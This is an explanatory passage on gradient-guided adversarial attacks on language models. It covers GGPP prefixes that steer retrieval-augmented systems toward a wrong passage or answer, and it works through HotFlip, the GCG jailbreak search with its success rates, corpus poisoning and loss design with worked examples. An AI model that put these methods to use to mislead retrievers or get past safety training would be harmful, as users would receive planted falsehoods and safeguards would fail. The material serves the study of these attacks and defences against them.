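# Gradient-guided adversarial prefixes that steer retrieval-augmented language models toward chosen wrong answers

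## What does it mean to steer a retrieval-augmented model to a chosen wrong answer?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question after receiving passages looked up in a document store. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a search component over Wikipedia to a text-generating model. Replacing the Wikipedia index with a newer one updated the system's answers without retraining. Developers now build search engines, chatbots and code assistants this way, partly because a model tends to make fewer factual errors when the relevant passage is in its input.

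That benefit depends on the system retrieving the right passage and the model using it. An adversarial prefix is a short run of tokens (words or pieces of words) that someone places before a question to change the system's output. The best-known method for finding such prefixes in RAG is Gradient Guided Prompt Perturbation (GGPP). *Prompt Perturbation in Retrieval-Augmented Generation based Large Language Models* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on open models. Prefixes of five or ten tokens often made a system retrieve a passage about the wrong person or the wrong book.

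### One question through the system

One question that Hu and colleagues used gives the birth date and country of the Swiss chemist Richard R. Ernst and asks why he won the Nobel Prize. Their document store holds a short passage on each laureate. According to the passage on Ernst, he won the 1991 chemistry prize for helping to develop high-resolution nuclear magnetic resonance spectroscopy, a technique for studying the structure of molecules.

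The system does much of its work before anyone asks anything. It splits each passage into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in these models has between 32,000 and about 152,000 entries. A model then converts the tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers that acts as the text's position in a space with many dimensions. Texts on similar subjects tend to land close together. Hu and colleagues compute the embedding as an average:

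e = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_L) / L

Here L is the number of tokens and each h is the vector that the model's last layer produces at one token. In most of the models tested, the vector at each token also depends on the tokens before it, so text at the front of a question can affect every term in the average.

When the question arrives, the system embeds it too. The retriever, the part that does the looking up, compares the question's embedding with those of the passages, commonly by cosine similarity:

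cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The value is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In top-k retrieval, the retriever returns the k passages with the highest scores. The system's designer chooses k. Lewis and colleagues trained with k set to 5 and 10, over a store of 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia.

The system then combines its instructions, the returned passages and the question into a prompt and passes it to the generator, the language model that writes the answer one token at a time. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this step as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where y is the answer, F the generator, q the question, R(q, D) the passages that the retriever returns from the store D, and P the instructions. Because q is an input to both R and F, text added to the question can reach both the retriever and the generator.

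A generator can still answer correctly when given a bad passage, because training leaves a good deal of factual information in the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues call this parametric memory, as opposed to the non-parametric memory of the document store. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, their system gave the correct answer 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained it.

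How often a model follows a passage that contradicts its weights depends partly on the passage and the question. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Longpre and colleagues replaced the name in a passage with another and found that models kept to the remembered answer 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues supplied fluent passages written to contradict the model's memory, and the answers followed the passage 96% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), models rely on their weights for well-known facts and on the passage where their confidence is low. *DenialRAG* (2026) adds that stronger and more recent models may resist a passage that merely asserts a conflicting answer.

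### From Ernst to Fischer

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses embeddings with only two numbers. The passage on Ernst is at (1, 0), the passage on another chemistry laureate, Ernst Otto Fischer, is at (0, 1), and a passage on a third laureate is at (−0.6, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine between two of them is the sum of the products of their coordinates. The table shows the unaltered question and two prefixes of different strength.

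| Question | Embedding | Score: Ernst | Score: Fischer | Score: third laureate | Top 1 | Top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 | Ernst | Ernst, Fischer |
| With a weak prefix | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.28 | Fischer | Fischer, Ernst |
| With a strong prefix | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Fischer | Fischer, third laureate |

The weak prefix is enough if the system retrieves only one passage, but if it retrieves two, the passage on Ernst still reaches the generator, which can answer from it. Hu and colleagues therefore designed GGPP both to bring the attacker's target passage into the top k and to push out the original passage, which the system retrieves for the unaltered question.

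The pair in the table comes from their paper. In its appendix, a prefix before the question about Richard R. Ernst makes the system return the passage on Ernst Otto Fischer, a German who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on organometallic "sandwich" compounds. The prefix is a start-of-text marker followed by Fischer's full name.

This example illustrates the mechanism well but is weak evidence of how well the method works. Anyone could have written the prefix by hand, and the two men share a name and a field, so it took little to shift retrieval from one to the other. Other prefixes in the appendix are strings of fragments that nobody would type, and some of them lead to passages on people with much less in common. For Ernst and Fischer, the appendix shows only the retrieved passages and no generated answer.

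The passage on Fischer contains nothing false either. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GGPP as a way to retrieve "false documents", which is a little misleading here because the passage is only about the wrong person. A falsehood appears only if the generator credits Ernst with Fischer's compounds. The "original passage" is not necessarily the correct one. In another of the published examples, a question about the dancer Fred Astaire retrieves a passage on the actor Randolph Scott even without a prefix.

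### A chosen error and any error

An attacker who wants the system to answer "sandwich compounds" has a harder task than one who would accept any wrong answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, call an attack on a classifier targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. By the same distinction, in the Ernst example, an answer that credits him with discovering penicillin would count as a success only for an untargeted attack.

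In a test on 300 entries about celebrities' occupations, Hu and colleagues use a "success rate", which covers only the wrong answers they chose beforehand, and an "error rate", which covers all wrong answers. A prefix can produce a high error rate by confusing the model without steering it toward the chosen answer.

Tran and colleagues use "targeted" in a second sense, for attacks aimed at particular questions or topics, and call an attack untargeted if it degrades answers across a wide range of questions. GGPP is targeted under either definition because it builds each prefix for one known question and one chosen passage. However, the choice of passage does not by itself determine the model's answer.

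### Two routes to a false answer

Hu and colleagues write the probability of an answer v to a question u as a sum over passages X:

P(v | u) = Σ P(X | u) · P(v | u, X)

The first factor is the chance that the retriever returns a given passage, and the second is the chance that the generator produces the answer from the question and that passage. Adding a prefix to u can change both factors.

On the retrieval route, the prefix changes P(X | u), and the generator receives a passage about something else. The generator may still work as intended. Its answer can have high context faithfulness, meaning that it closely follows the passages the model was given, even when those passages are the wrong ones. But the wrong passage may not produce the chosen wrong answer. Given only the Fischer passage, the generator might attribute the sandwich compounds to Ernst, answer correctly from its weights, or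 reply that the passages do not cover Ernst. Only the first gives the attacker the chosen answer, so a count of swapped passages can easily exceed the count of chosen wrong answers.

On the generation route, the retriever returns the correct passage on Ernst, which mentions magnetic resonance, but the prefix acts on P(v | u, X) so that the model still answers "sandwich compounds". Only this route overrides retrieved context in the strict sense, because on the retrieval route the correct context never reaches the generator.

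Evidence for the generation route must meet a stricter test: the correct passage must be in the prompt, and the same model must answer correctly from the same prompt without the prefix. Otherwise, the model might have made the error anyway. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict that can produce such errors without an attacker: between a passage and the model's weights, between passages, and within the weights, where differently worded questions produce different answers. The third kind complicates prefix research because adding a prefix also rewords the question.

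The GGPP paper mainly measures whether a prefix changes which passages a system retrieves. Its abstract reports success in steering RAG systems "to targeted wrong answers", and an opening illustration shows one case in which Mistral-7B gives a wrong answer. The main experiments, however, count how often the target passage ranks first or in the top ten. Although the celebrity test counts answers, Hu and colleagues ran it on language models without retrieval, so there was no correct passage for the prefix to override. The paper gives good grounds for thinking that prefixes can mislead a retriever, but much less evidence on whether they can override a correct passage that has already been retrieved.

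### A clean store and a planted document

Here the attacker changes the question and leaves the document store untouched. A larger body of research studies attackers who add a document to the store and leave the question alone. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 begin by poisoning the stored knowledge and only 5, including GGPP, begin by manipulating retrieval. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, assumes an attacker who can add documents, typically one for each target question, but cannot edit or delete existing ones.

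A planted document can state the false answer outright, and it remains in the store to affect anyone who later asks the question, whereas a prefix affects only the questions it is attached to. If the prefix works by changing which passages are retrieved, it is also limited to those already in the store. An attacker who wants the model to say that Ernst's prize was for sandwich compounds therefore needs a store with a passage about them. But the attacker doesn't need write access to the store or much knowledge of it. Hu and colleagues point out that GGPP requires only the original passage and the target passage.

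### White-box and black-box access

GGPP requires access to the model that computes the embeddings. In a NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attack as one that assumes full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attack assumes little or no knowledge, and often only the ability to send queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box access is useful for finding prefixes because the model's weights let an attacker compute gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would change a score. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box assumptions are very strong, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst case.

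An attacker may have full access to one part of a RAG system but not another, so Tran and colleagues specify access separately for the retriever and the generator. For example, an attacker might have the weights of a freely downloadable embedding model but be able to use the generator only through a company's interface. In the GGPP experiments, one language model serves as both retriever and generator, so this distinction doesn't apply.

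These attacks don't require gradients. *DeRAG* (Wang and Yu, 2025) uses a trial-and-error search that breeds and selects short token strings, which it places after the question instead of before it. In its worked example, the question asks for the capital of France, and the search tries to rank a passage on Madrid above one on Paris. Wang and Yu call the method black-box because it works without weights or gradients, but the search scores each candidate by the cosine similarity between embeddings. Tran and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who can see which documents are retrieved but has no access to embeddings. If a public chatbot shows only its final answer, an attacker can't see the retrieved documents either.

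## How can a gradient choose words?

An attacker can apply a gradient directly to an image, because a pixel can become slightly brighter. Text doesn't allow such small changes, since a prefix can contain the token "chemist" or "physicist" but nothing in between. GGPP and related methods therefore use the gradient only to pick candidate tokens, then run the model to check them.

### The size of the search

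The simplest alternative would be to try every prefix. The number of possible prefixes, as Hu and colleagues note, is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the prefix length. Mistral-7B, one of the models they tested, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 3.4 × 10²² (32,000⁵) possible five-token prefixes. At a million prefixes per second, testing them all would take about a billion years.

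A more practical search starts with an arbitrary prefix and improves it one token at a time. Each of the five tokens has 31,999 possible replacements, so there are 159,995 possible swaps in each round. Testing each swap takes a forward pass, which is a run of the model from input to output. A search of 100 rounds would therefore need about 16 million forward passes. A gradient lets the attacker skip most of them.

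### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model first converts each token to a vector, using a table with one vector for every vocabulary entry. These token embeddings are the model's input and are separate from the question embedding that the retriever uses. The attacker needs a loss, a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants. The loss changes smoothly with the token embeddings, so it has a gradient, even though only 32,000 points in the embedding space correspond to real tokens.

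Suppose, for simplicity, that each token embedding is a single number e and that the loss is (e − 1)². The current token's embedding is 0, and the vocabulary has three other tokens, with embeddings 0.5, 1 and 3. At 0 the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, so the loss falls as e increases from 0.

One option is to take a small step in that direction and then choose the nearest token, but that may be the original token. For example, a step from 0 to 0.2 leads back to the token at 0. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) tried this approach on real models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, and it converged more slowly than a method that estimates the effect of each complete swap.

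That estimate goes back to Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. It treats the loss as if it were a straight line through the current point:

L(e′) ≈ L(e) + ∇L(e) · (e′ − e)

Here e is the embedding of the current token, e′ is the embedding of the replacement, and ∇L(e) is the gradient at the current token. Moving L(e) to the other side gives the predicted change in loss, which is the gradient times the difference between the two embeddings. This is a first-order Taylor approximation.

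A backward pass, which works from the loss back to the input, gives the gradient at every position at once. Scoring each candidate then takes only one dot product. In all the models Wallace and colleagues attacked, scoring the whole vocabulary this way took less computation than a single forward pass.

Programmers usually get these scores through one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the token's place and 0 everywhere else. As *ADAPT* (2026) explains, multiplying this vector by the embedding table gives the same result as looking the token up, but unlike the lookup, the multiplication has a gradient. The gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary token, equal to ∇L(e) times that token's embedding. Subtracting the current token's entry from a candidate's entry gives the predicted change in loss. The amount subtracted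 is the same for every candidate at a given position, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

Ebrahimi and colleagues used the estimate against a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four subjects. To cause mistakes, they looked for swaps that would raise the loss on the correct subject. Changing the last letter of "mood" was enough to move a story about the South African township of Soweto from world news to science and technology. When the search could change up to 10% of the characters, it fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even counting only wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.9.

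Replacing whole words was much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues required replacement words to keep the meaning of a film review, the search succeeded on only 2% of reviews. An attacker who adds a prefix doesn't face that restriction, because the question stays intact and the added tokens don't have to mean anything.

### Why the candidates need testing

In the one-dimensional example, the predicted change for each candidate is −2 times its distance from 0. The true change is the new loss minus the old loss of 1.

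| Candidate token | Predicted change | New loss | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | −6 | 4 | +3 |

The estimate ranks the token at 3 first, although it is the only candidate that increases the loss. The gradient correctly shows that the loss starts to fall at 0, but it contains no information about the rise after 1. Swapping one token for another is often a long jump, and the straight-line estimate is reliable only over short distances. Computing the true loss for all three candidates solves the problem here, because the token at 1 has the lowest loss.

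With more dimensions, direction matters too. Suppose the gradient is (−1, 0), so the loss falls fastest along the first axis. A candidate one unit away in that direction has a predicted change of −1. Another candidate, 2 units along the first axis and 5 along the second, has a predicted change of −2 and ranks higher, even though most of the jump is sideways. *TAO-Attack* (2026) identifies this as a source of wasted effort in later search methods, because the dot product combines the direction of a jump with its length. Its method prioritizes direction.

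### From triggers to Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Wallace and colleagues used the estimate to find triggers, short token sequences that produce a chosen output when added to any input of a given kind. Their search starts with a filler word, such as "the", repeated to the desired length. It computes the gradient over a batch of examples and lists the most promising tokens for each position. Then, working from left to right, it measures the true loss for the candidates at each position. It can also use beam search, which keeps several sequences, for example five, in case a slightly worse choice now leads to a better sequence later.

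They also targeted false answers in reading-comprehension models, which answer a question by selecting a stretch of text from a paragraph. For "where" questions, they put "new york" into the trigger, optimised the tokens around it and placed the whole sequence in front of the paragraph. The model selected exactly "new york" for 46.7% of these questions. A trigger built the same way around "january 2014" succeeded for 44.0% of "when" questions. Adding the false answer without the optimised tokens worked much less often.

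Part of the explanation is how those models chose answers. When Wallace and colleagues cut each question down to its question word, the triggers for "who", "when" and "where" succeeded every time, apparently because the model preferred any text of the right type. The attack also had an advantage over a prefix on a question, because it put the false answer in the passage, where the model could select it.

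Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the search that GGPP adapts. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed it to make chat models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Each round has five steps:

1. Compute the gradient for every token in the added text.
2. For each position, list the k tokens with the best predicted changes.
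3. Draw B swaps at random from these lists, each changing one token.
4. Run the model on each of the B altered texts and measure the true loss.
5. Keep the text with the lowest loss and start the next round from it.

In their main comparison, Zou and colleagues optimised 20 tokens for 500 rounds, with k = 256 and B = 512. A vocabulary of 32,000 gives nearly 640,000 possible swaps, which the gradient narrows to 20 × 256 = 5,120. Each round computes the model's actual loss for a tenth of these and picks the swap with the lowest loss.

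An earlier method called AutoPrompt works almost the same way as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. With the same number of tests per round, GCG made the chat model Vicuna-7B produce an exact string chosen beforehand in 88% of attempts, against 25% for AutoPrompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat the figures were 57% and 3%. GCG probably does better because most positions have no good swap at a given moment, so it helps to search all of them. Zou and colleagues also tried PEZ and GBDA, which optimise continuous stand-ins for the tokens, but neither produced an exact match.

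GCG always moves to the best of the texts it has just tested, even if that text is worse than the current one. This can get the search out of a dead end, but it can also make it return to the same texts repeatedly. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found the original algorithm prone to such loops with sequences of two to five tokens, and adopted changes from a later variant, Faster-GCG. This is relevant to GGPP, whose shorter prefixes have five tokens. Hu and colleagues avoid loops by accepting a swap only if it lowers the best loss so far, but a search with that rule can get stuck.

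### What the search minimises

The five steps work with any loss that has a gradient. An attacker who wants a particular answer v can use the negative log-likelihood:

L = −log P(v | prompt)

P(v | prompt) is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the ones before it. Suppose the false answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1. The product is 0.05 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.0. If a swap raises the second probability to 0.6, the product rises to 0.3 and the loss falls to about 1.2.

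Long answers are harder to force because every token has to match the target. In *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks with Diversity Guidance*, Zhang, Jing and Wan (2024) used GCG with ten added tokens to make Llama-2-7B-Chat produce offensive strings word for word. They tested 32 candidates at a time, far fewer than Zou and colleagues did.

| Length of target string | One run | At least one success in five runs |
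|---|---|---|
| One word | 65.75% | 93.15% |
| Two words | 21.61% | 52.12% |
| Three words | 10.46% | 29.44% |

The right-hand column shows how much a success rate can depend on the number of attempts. Each run follows one path of single-token swaps from its starting point, and another run may find a better path.

For the retriever, the attacker can use a distance between embeddings instead. In the Ernst example, a simple choice would be 1 minus the cosine similarity between the question and the passage on Fischer. This loss is 0.40 for the unaltered question, 0.20 with the weak prefix and 0 with the strong one. GGPP's loss also includes a term that pushes the question away from the original passage. Neither loss requires the attacker to specify an answer or the model to generate one.

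Researchers had already used a distance of this kind to write documents that a retriever would return for many questions. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) reproduced that work in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*. Their search picks a random position in a 50-token passage, uses the gradient to list 100 replacements, and measures the actual similarity between each altered passage and the questions. It keeps the best replacement only if the similarity has increased. Generating one passage originally took about four hours on a single graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes, mainly by aiming at the average embedding of a group of questions instead of at each question. This change wouldn't speed up GGPP much, since GGPP already aims at a single passage for a single question.

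### Choosing a false statement without retrieval

In *LLM Lies*, Yao, Ning and colleagues (2023) used gradient-guided token replacement to induce factual errors a few months before the GGPP paper appeared. They collected common-knowledge questions, had language models answer them and checked the answers by hand. They made each answer false by replacing its subject, predicate or object. In one case, they changed the founder of Apple to the businessman Barry Diller. They then searched for a prompt that would make the model give that false answer, using the likelihood loss and the same pattern of listing, sampling and testing as GCG.

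Yao and colleagues ran the search both from the original question, replacing a limited number of its tokens, and from 20 random tokens without the question. Human judges decided whether the model's reply matched the false answer.

| Starting point | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Original question, some tokens replaced | 92.31% | 53.85% |
| 20 random tokens | 80.77% | 30.77% |

Longer random prompts worked better on Llama-2, with a rate of 23.08% at 10 tokens and 65.38% at 30. All these percentages are whole multiples of 1/26, which suggests a test set of 26 questions. If so, going from 10 to 20 tokens added two questions, which could easily be chance, while going from 20 to 30 added nine.

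The results show that a gradient search can find prompts that produce particular false statements, not just errors in general. Random damage to a question would rarely make a model name Barry Diller as the founder of Apple. But some of the published prompts contain hints at the wrong answer. The altered question about the capital of France contains the letters "UK", and the model answers London. The one about the president during the American Civil War contains most of the name "Napoleon", and the model answers Napoleon Bonaparte. These hints resemble the GGPP prefix that simply names Fischer. Yao and colleagues don't report how often inserting a hint by hand would give the same result.

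The success rate for Llama-2 may also be somewhat too high. The appendix lists 14 replies to altered questions, which matches the reported 53.85% of 26, so the judges probably counted all of them as successes. In two, the model states the false answer and then corrects itself, for instance by explaining that Napoleon was never president of the United States. In a third, the model had already answered the unaltered question incorrectly.

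The search also differed from a prefix attack on RAG because it rewrote or replaced the question, which a prefix leaves intact. In addition, the models answered without retrieval, as in the GGPP paper's celebrity test, so there was no correct passage to override.

Yao and colleagues also argue mathematically that perturbing the input can make a transformer, the type of network behind these models, produce any output. Their proof concerns a single attention block, one component of the network, and assumes that the attacker can give embeddings any values. By setting embeddings freely, the researchers could make Vicuna-7B output 99.86% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Someone typing text into a system can only use embeddings that correspond to tokens, so they have to search for tokens that work, and this search fails more often.

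### The cost of a search, and faster versions

With Zou and colleagues' settings, one search tests up to 512 × 500 = 256,000 altered texts. The search from random tokens in *LLM Lies* could test 1,024 texts in each of 1,000 rounds, or just over a million, though it stopped as soon as the false answer appeared. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which used GCG to reconstruct a prompt from a model's output, reports roughly 490,700 forward passes for a run of 700 rounds with 700 candidates each. These numbers are far smaller than 3.4 × 10²², and a graphics processor can handle many candidates at once. But each search covers only one target, so an attacker who needs a separate prefix for each question has to repeat the search every time.

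One way to reduce the computation is to predict the gradient instead of running a backward pass. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) train a simple linear formula to do this from vectors that the model already computes during a forward pass. Their version of GCG uses the predicted gradient to propose swaps but still uses the true loss to select among them. A somewhat inaccurate prediction therefore does little harm, as long as enough useful tokens make it onto the candidate lists.

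This version processed prompts about 1.5 to 3 times as fast as ordinary GCG. The paper's headline figure, a 532% increase in successful attacks per second, comes from a different kind of attack that changes embeddings directly, which someone who can only enter text can't do. Speeding up that attack also lowered its success rate on the model Qwen3-4B, from 12.6% of attempts to 6.8%.

The token search worked about as well with the predicted gradient as with the exact one. Ciosek and colleagues used only 25 rounds of search to optimise ten tokens placed after a harmful request, then measured how often the model complied. On the HarmBench test set, Qwen2.5-3B complied 49.4% of the time with the exact gradient and 50.9% with the predicted one. For Llama-2-7B, the rates were 17.2% and 19.4%. With ten random tokens instead, the rates were 5.9% for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1% for Llama-2-7B, so the search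 accounted for most of the successes on Qwen2.5-3B but a smaller share on Llama-2-7B.

The newer Qwen3-4B was much more resistant, with rates of 5.0% and 4.4%. On a second test set, JailbreakBench, neither version ever succeeded against it. A gradient that is faster to compute lets an attacker run more searches in the same time, but it doesn't make each round any better at finding a good swap.

Other researchers have improved the search procedure. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new variants of more than 30 existing methods. In tests of forcing a model to output random token sequences with a fixed amount of computation, the best variant reached a loss ten times lower than the best tuned earlier method.

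## How does a prefix make the retriever fetch the wrong passage?

GGPP searches for a prefix that moves the retriever's embedding of a question toward one passage and away from another. Like GCG, it swaps tokens and tests the results, but it scores each prefix by where that embedding ends up.

### What the prefix has to achieve

GGPP has to bring the target passage into the top k and push the original passage out, ideally ranking the target first. Hu and colleagues consider this harder than getting a chat model to ignore its safety training, because meeting both conditions restricts where the embedding can land.

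A prefix's tokens count toward the average that forms the embedding, so five tokens before a 20-token question supply a fifth of the total. They also change the vectors at the question's own tokens. Text added at the end couldn't do this in GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, the models in the first experiments, because their causal attention lets each token's vector depend only on that token and earlier ones. *MEXA* (2024), which evaluates how well English-centred models handle other languages, avoids plain averaging because, in causal models, averaging biases a sentence's embedding toward the opening words.

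Hu and colleagues found signs of the indirect effect in GPT-J-6B using causal tracing, which corrupts a model's internal states and then restores them one at a time to see which ones bring back the lost information. In a question about a Nobel laureate, the tokens of the laureate's name stood out, but adding a GGPP prefix made the signal there disappear from the attention layers and the blocks between them. The published traces cover only one question, so they don't show how often this happens.

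The advantage of the front position may not extend to models without causal attention, such as BERT, where each token's vector depends on the tokens on both sides. Wang and Yu ran their gradient-free search on BERT embeddings, placing the adversarial tokens at either the start or the end of the question. They used 100 questions or claims from each of three datasets and counted how often the target passage ranked first.

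| Dataset | Prefix | Suffix | At least one of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiQA (finance questions) | 31 | 31 | 45 |
| FEVER (claims to check) | 31 | 29 | 36 |
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 30 | 26 | 41 |

The two positions worked about equally well, but often on different questions.

### Two versions of the loss

Let q be the embedding of the question with its prefix, t the embedding of the target passage and o that of the original passage. The first version of the GGPP paper, from February 2024, uses this loss:

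L = σ(d(q, t)) + λ · (1 − σ(d(q, o)))

Here d is the squared distance between two embeddings, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The first term pulls the question toward the target t, because it falls as the distance between them shrinks. The second term pushes the question away from the original o, because it falls as that distance grows. The weight λ sets the strength of the push relative to the pull and is 1 by default.

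The sigmoid flattens at large distances because e^(−x) shrinks very quickly as x grows.

| Distance | Squared distance x | σ(x) | Slope at x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 |

Hu and colleagues chose the sigmoid to balance the two distances in the search. The sigmoid flattens as distance grows, so the closer passage gets more weight. For example, if the squared distance is 0.5 to the original passage and 6 to the target, a small change in the first affects the loss about 95 times as much as an equal change in the second. The search therefore mostly moves the question away from the original, in whatever direction works, and the pull toward the target becomes important only once the question is near it.

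With λ = 0, only the pull remains, and the sigmoid barely affects which tokens the search picks, since a shorter distance always gives a lower loss. The exception is when x passes about 17, where ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds σ(x) to exactly 1. The computed gradient is then zero, and every candidate token looks equally good.

The effect of the flattening depends on the scale of the embeddings. The paper's pseudocode computes d as a mean squared error, which averages over all coordinates, and these models' embeddings have 4,096 coordinates. If two embeddings differ by 0.1 in each coordinate, the mean squared error is 0.01, where the sigmoid is close to a straight line and the two terms carry nearly equal weight. The total squared distance would be about 41, where the sigmoid is effectively flat.

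A later version of the paper adds a loss based on cosine similarity:

L = (1 − cos(q, t)) + λ · cos(q, o)

This loss also combines a pull toward the target with a push away from the original, but it uses only the vectors' directions, not their lengths. It suits retrievers that rank passages by cosine similarity. It is also closer to how developers train some current embedding models. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), for example, describes Qwen3 Embedding as trained with cosine similarity.

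### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the target passage is at (1, 0) and the original is at (0, 1). The question has two tokens, each with the vector (0, 1), and the prefix is a single token. If the prefix token is also at (0, 1), the average of the three vectors is (0, 1), the same as the original passage. With λ = 1, the cosine loss is (1 − 0) + 1 = 2.

Changing the prefix token to one at (3, 0) makes the average ((3, 0) + (0, 1) + (0, 1)) / 3, or about (1, 0.67). The cosine similarity is then 0.83 with the target and 0.55 with the original, and the loss is 0.17 + 0.55 = 0.72. The table also includes a token at (1, 0) and the change in loss that the gradient predicts for each swap.

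| Prefix token | Predicted change | Average | Score: target | Score: original | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| (1, 0) | −0.33 | (0.33, 0.67) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 1.45 |
| (3, 0) | −1.00 | (1, 0.67) | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The gradient ranks the two candidates correctly but underestimates both improvements. At the starting point, the similarity to the original is at its maximum, so its slope is zero. The push therefore adds nothing to the gradient until the question has started to move, and the predicted change comes entirely from the pull.

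The token at (1, 0) points in the same direction as the one at (3, 0), but it is too short to outweigh the two question tokens, so the original passage still ranks above the target.

The example shows only the geometry. In a real model, embeddings depend on context, so changing the prefix token would also change the vectors at the question's tokens, and the prefix would do more than add its own vectors to a fixed sum.

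### What the loss leaves out

The loss compares the question with only two passages, but the retriever ranks every passage in the store. Suppose the store also contains a passage at (0.8, 0.6). With the token at (3, 0) as the prefix, the question's similarity to this passage is almost 1.00, well above its similarity of 0.83 to the target. If the system retrieves only one passage, the attack fails even though the loss has fallen from 2 to 0.72. If it retrieves two, the attack succeeds because the target ranks second and the original third.

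Reaching the lowest possible loss wouldn't solve this problem. With λ = 1, the cosine loss is lowest when the question points along the difference between the two passage embeddings, each scaled to length 1. In the example, this direction is (1, −1), 45 degrees past the target on the side away from the original. The overshoot is greater when the passages are similar, as short biographies of two laureates may well be. If their cosine similarity is 0.9, the direction with the lowest loss has a similarity of only 0.22 to the target, and many other passages could be closer. A five-token prefix probably can't move a question that far, but a lower loss still doesn't always mean a better rank for the target. A smaller λ reduces the overshoot.

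Wang and Yu use a loss based on ranking in their search. It measures how far the target's score falls below that of the passage currently in kth place, and it reaches zero when the target enters the top k. In the example with the extra passage and k = 1, the loss is 0.17. This loss measures part of the goal more directly than GGPP's does, but computing it requires scores for other passages in the store. Using plain cosine similarity as the objective instead didn't improve their results.

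### Starting from the target's own words

Hu and colleagues report that a direct application of GCG usually failed to move the question close to the target. GGPP therefore starts with a prefix made of words from the target passage. To choose them, it measures how much the passage's embedding depends on each word:

1. Compute the embedding of the target passage.
2. Replace one word with the string "[MASK]" and compute the embedding again.
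3. Measure the cosine distance between the two embeddings, which is 1 minus their cosine similarity.
4. Put the word back and repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other word.
5. Make the starting prefix from the words with the largest distances.

To illustrate this with the two-dimensional example, suppose the target passage at (1, 0) consists of three words with vectors (3, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the mask string has the vector (0, 1).

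| Masked word | Average after masking | Cosine distance from (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (0, 0.33) | 1.00 |
| (1, 1) | (0.67, 0) | 0.00 |
| (−1, −1) | (1.33, 0.67) | 0.11 |

The word at (3, 0) matters most, so a one-word prefix would start there. Here the search would already be over, because this token lifted the target above the original. Ranking the words in a 50-word passage takes only 51 forward passes and no gradient.

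The algorithm inserts a mask string, which is an odd choice for these models. BERT has a special [MASK] token because it was trained to fill in blanks, but GPT-J-6B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were trained to predict the next token, without a mask token. They process the string as ordinary text, so the measured distance reflects both the missing word and the presence of an unusual string.

Since every altered passage contains the same string, some of this disturbance probably cancels out in the ranking. But in a causal model, a string near the start changes the vectors for every later word, while a string at the end changes only its own part of the average. The procedure may therefore overrate the opening words, which in a biography usually include the person's name. It also treats words and tokens as interchangeable, although a long word such as "organometallic" can span several tokens.

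These flaws matter less than they would in a study of word importance, because the search can replace any badly chosen word. To test whether the starting words help, Hu and colleagues tracked the distance between one question and its target during the search, with λ set to 0. The distance fell faster with the starting words than without them, and the search succeeded sooner. That supports their explanation, but a test on one question can't measure how much the starting words raise the success rate.

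The prefix that replaced Ernst with Fischer looks like a starting prefix that the search hardly changed, so most of its effect may have come from copying Fischer's name. A control that attached the starting words without running the search would test this by showing which passages the system retrieves.

### The search loop

Once it has a starting prefix, GGPP repeats the following round:

1. Join the prefix to the question, compute the embedding and calculate the loss.
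2. Use the gradient to list promising replacement tokens for each position in the prefix.
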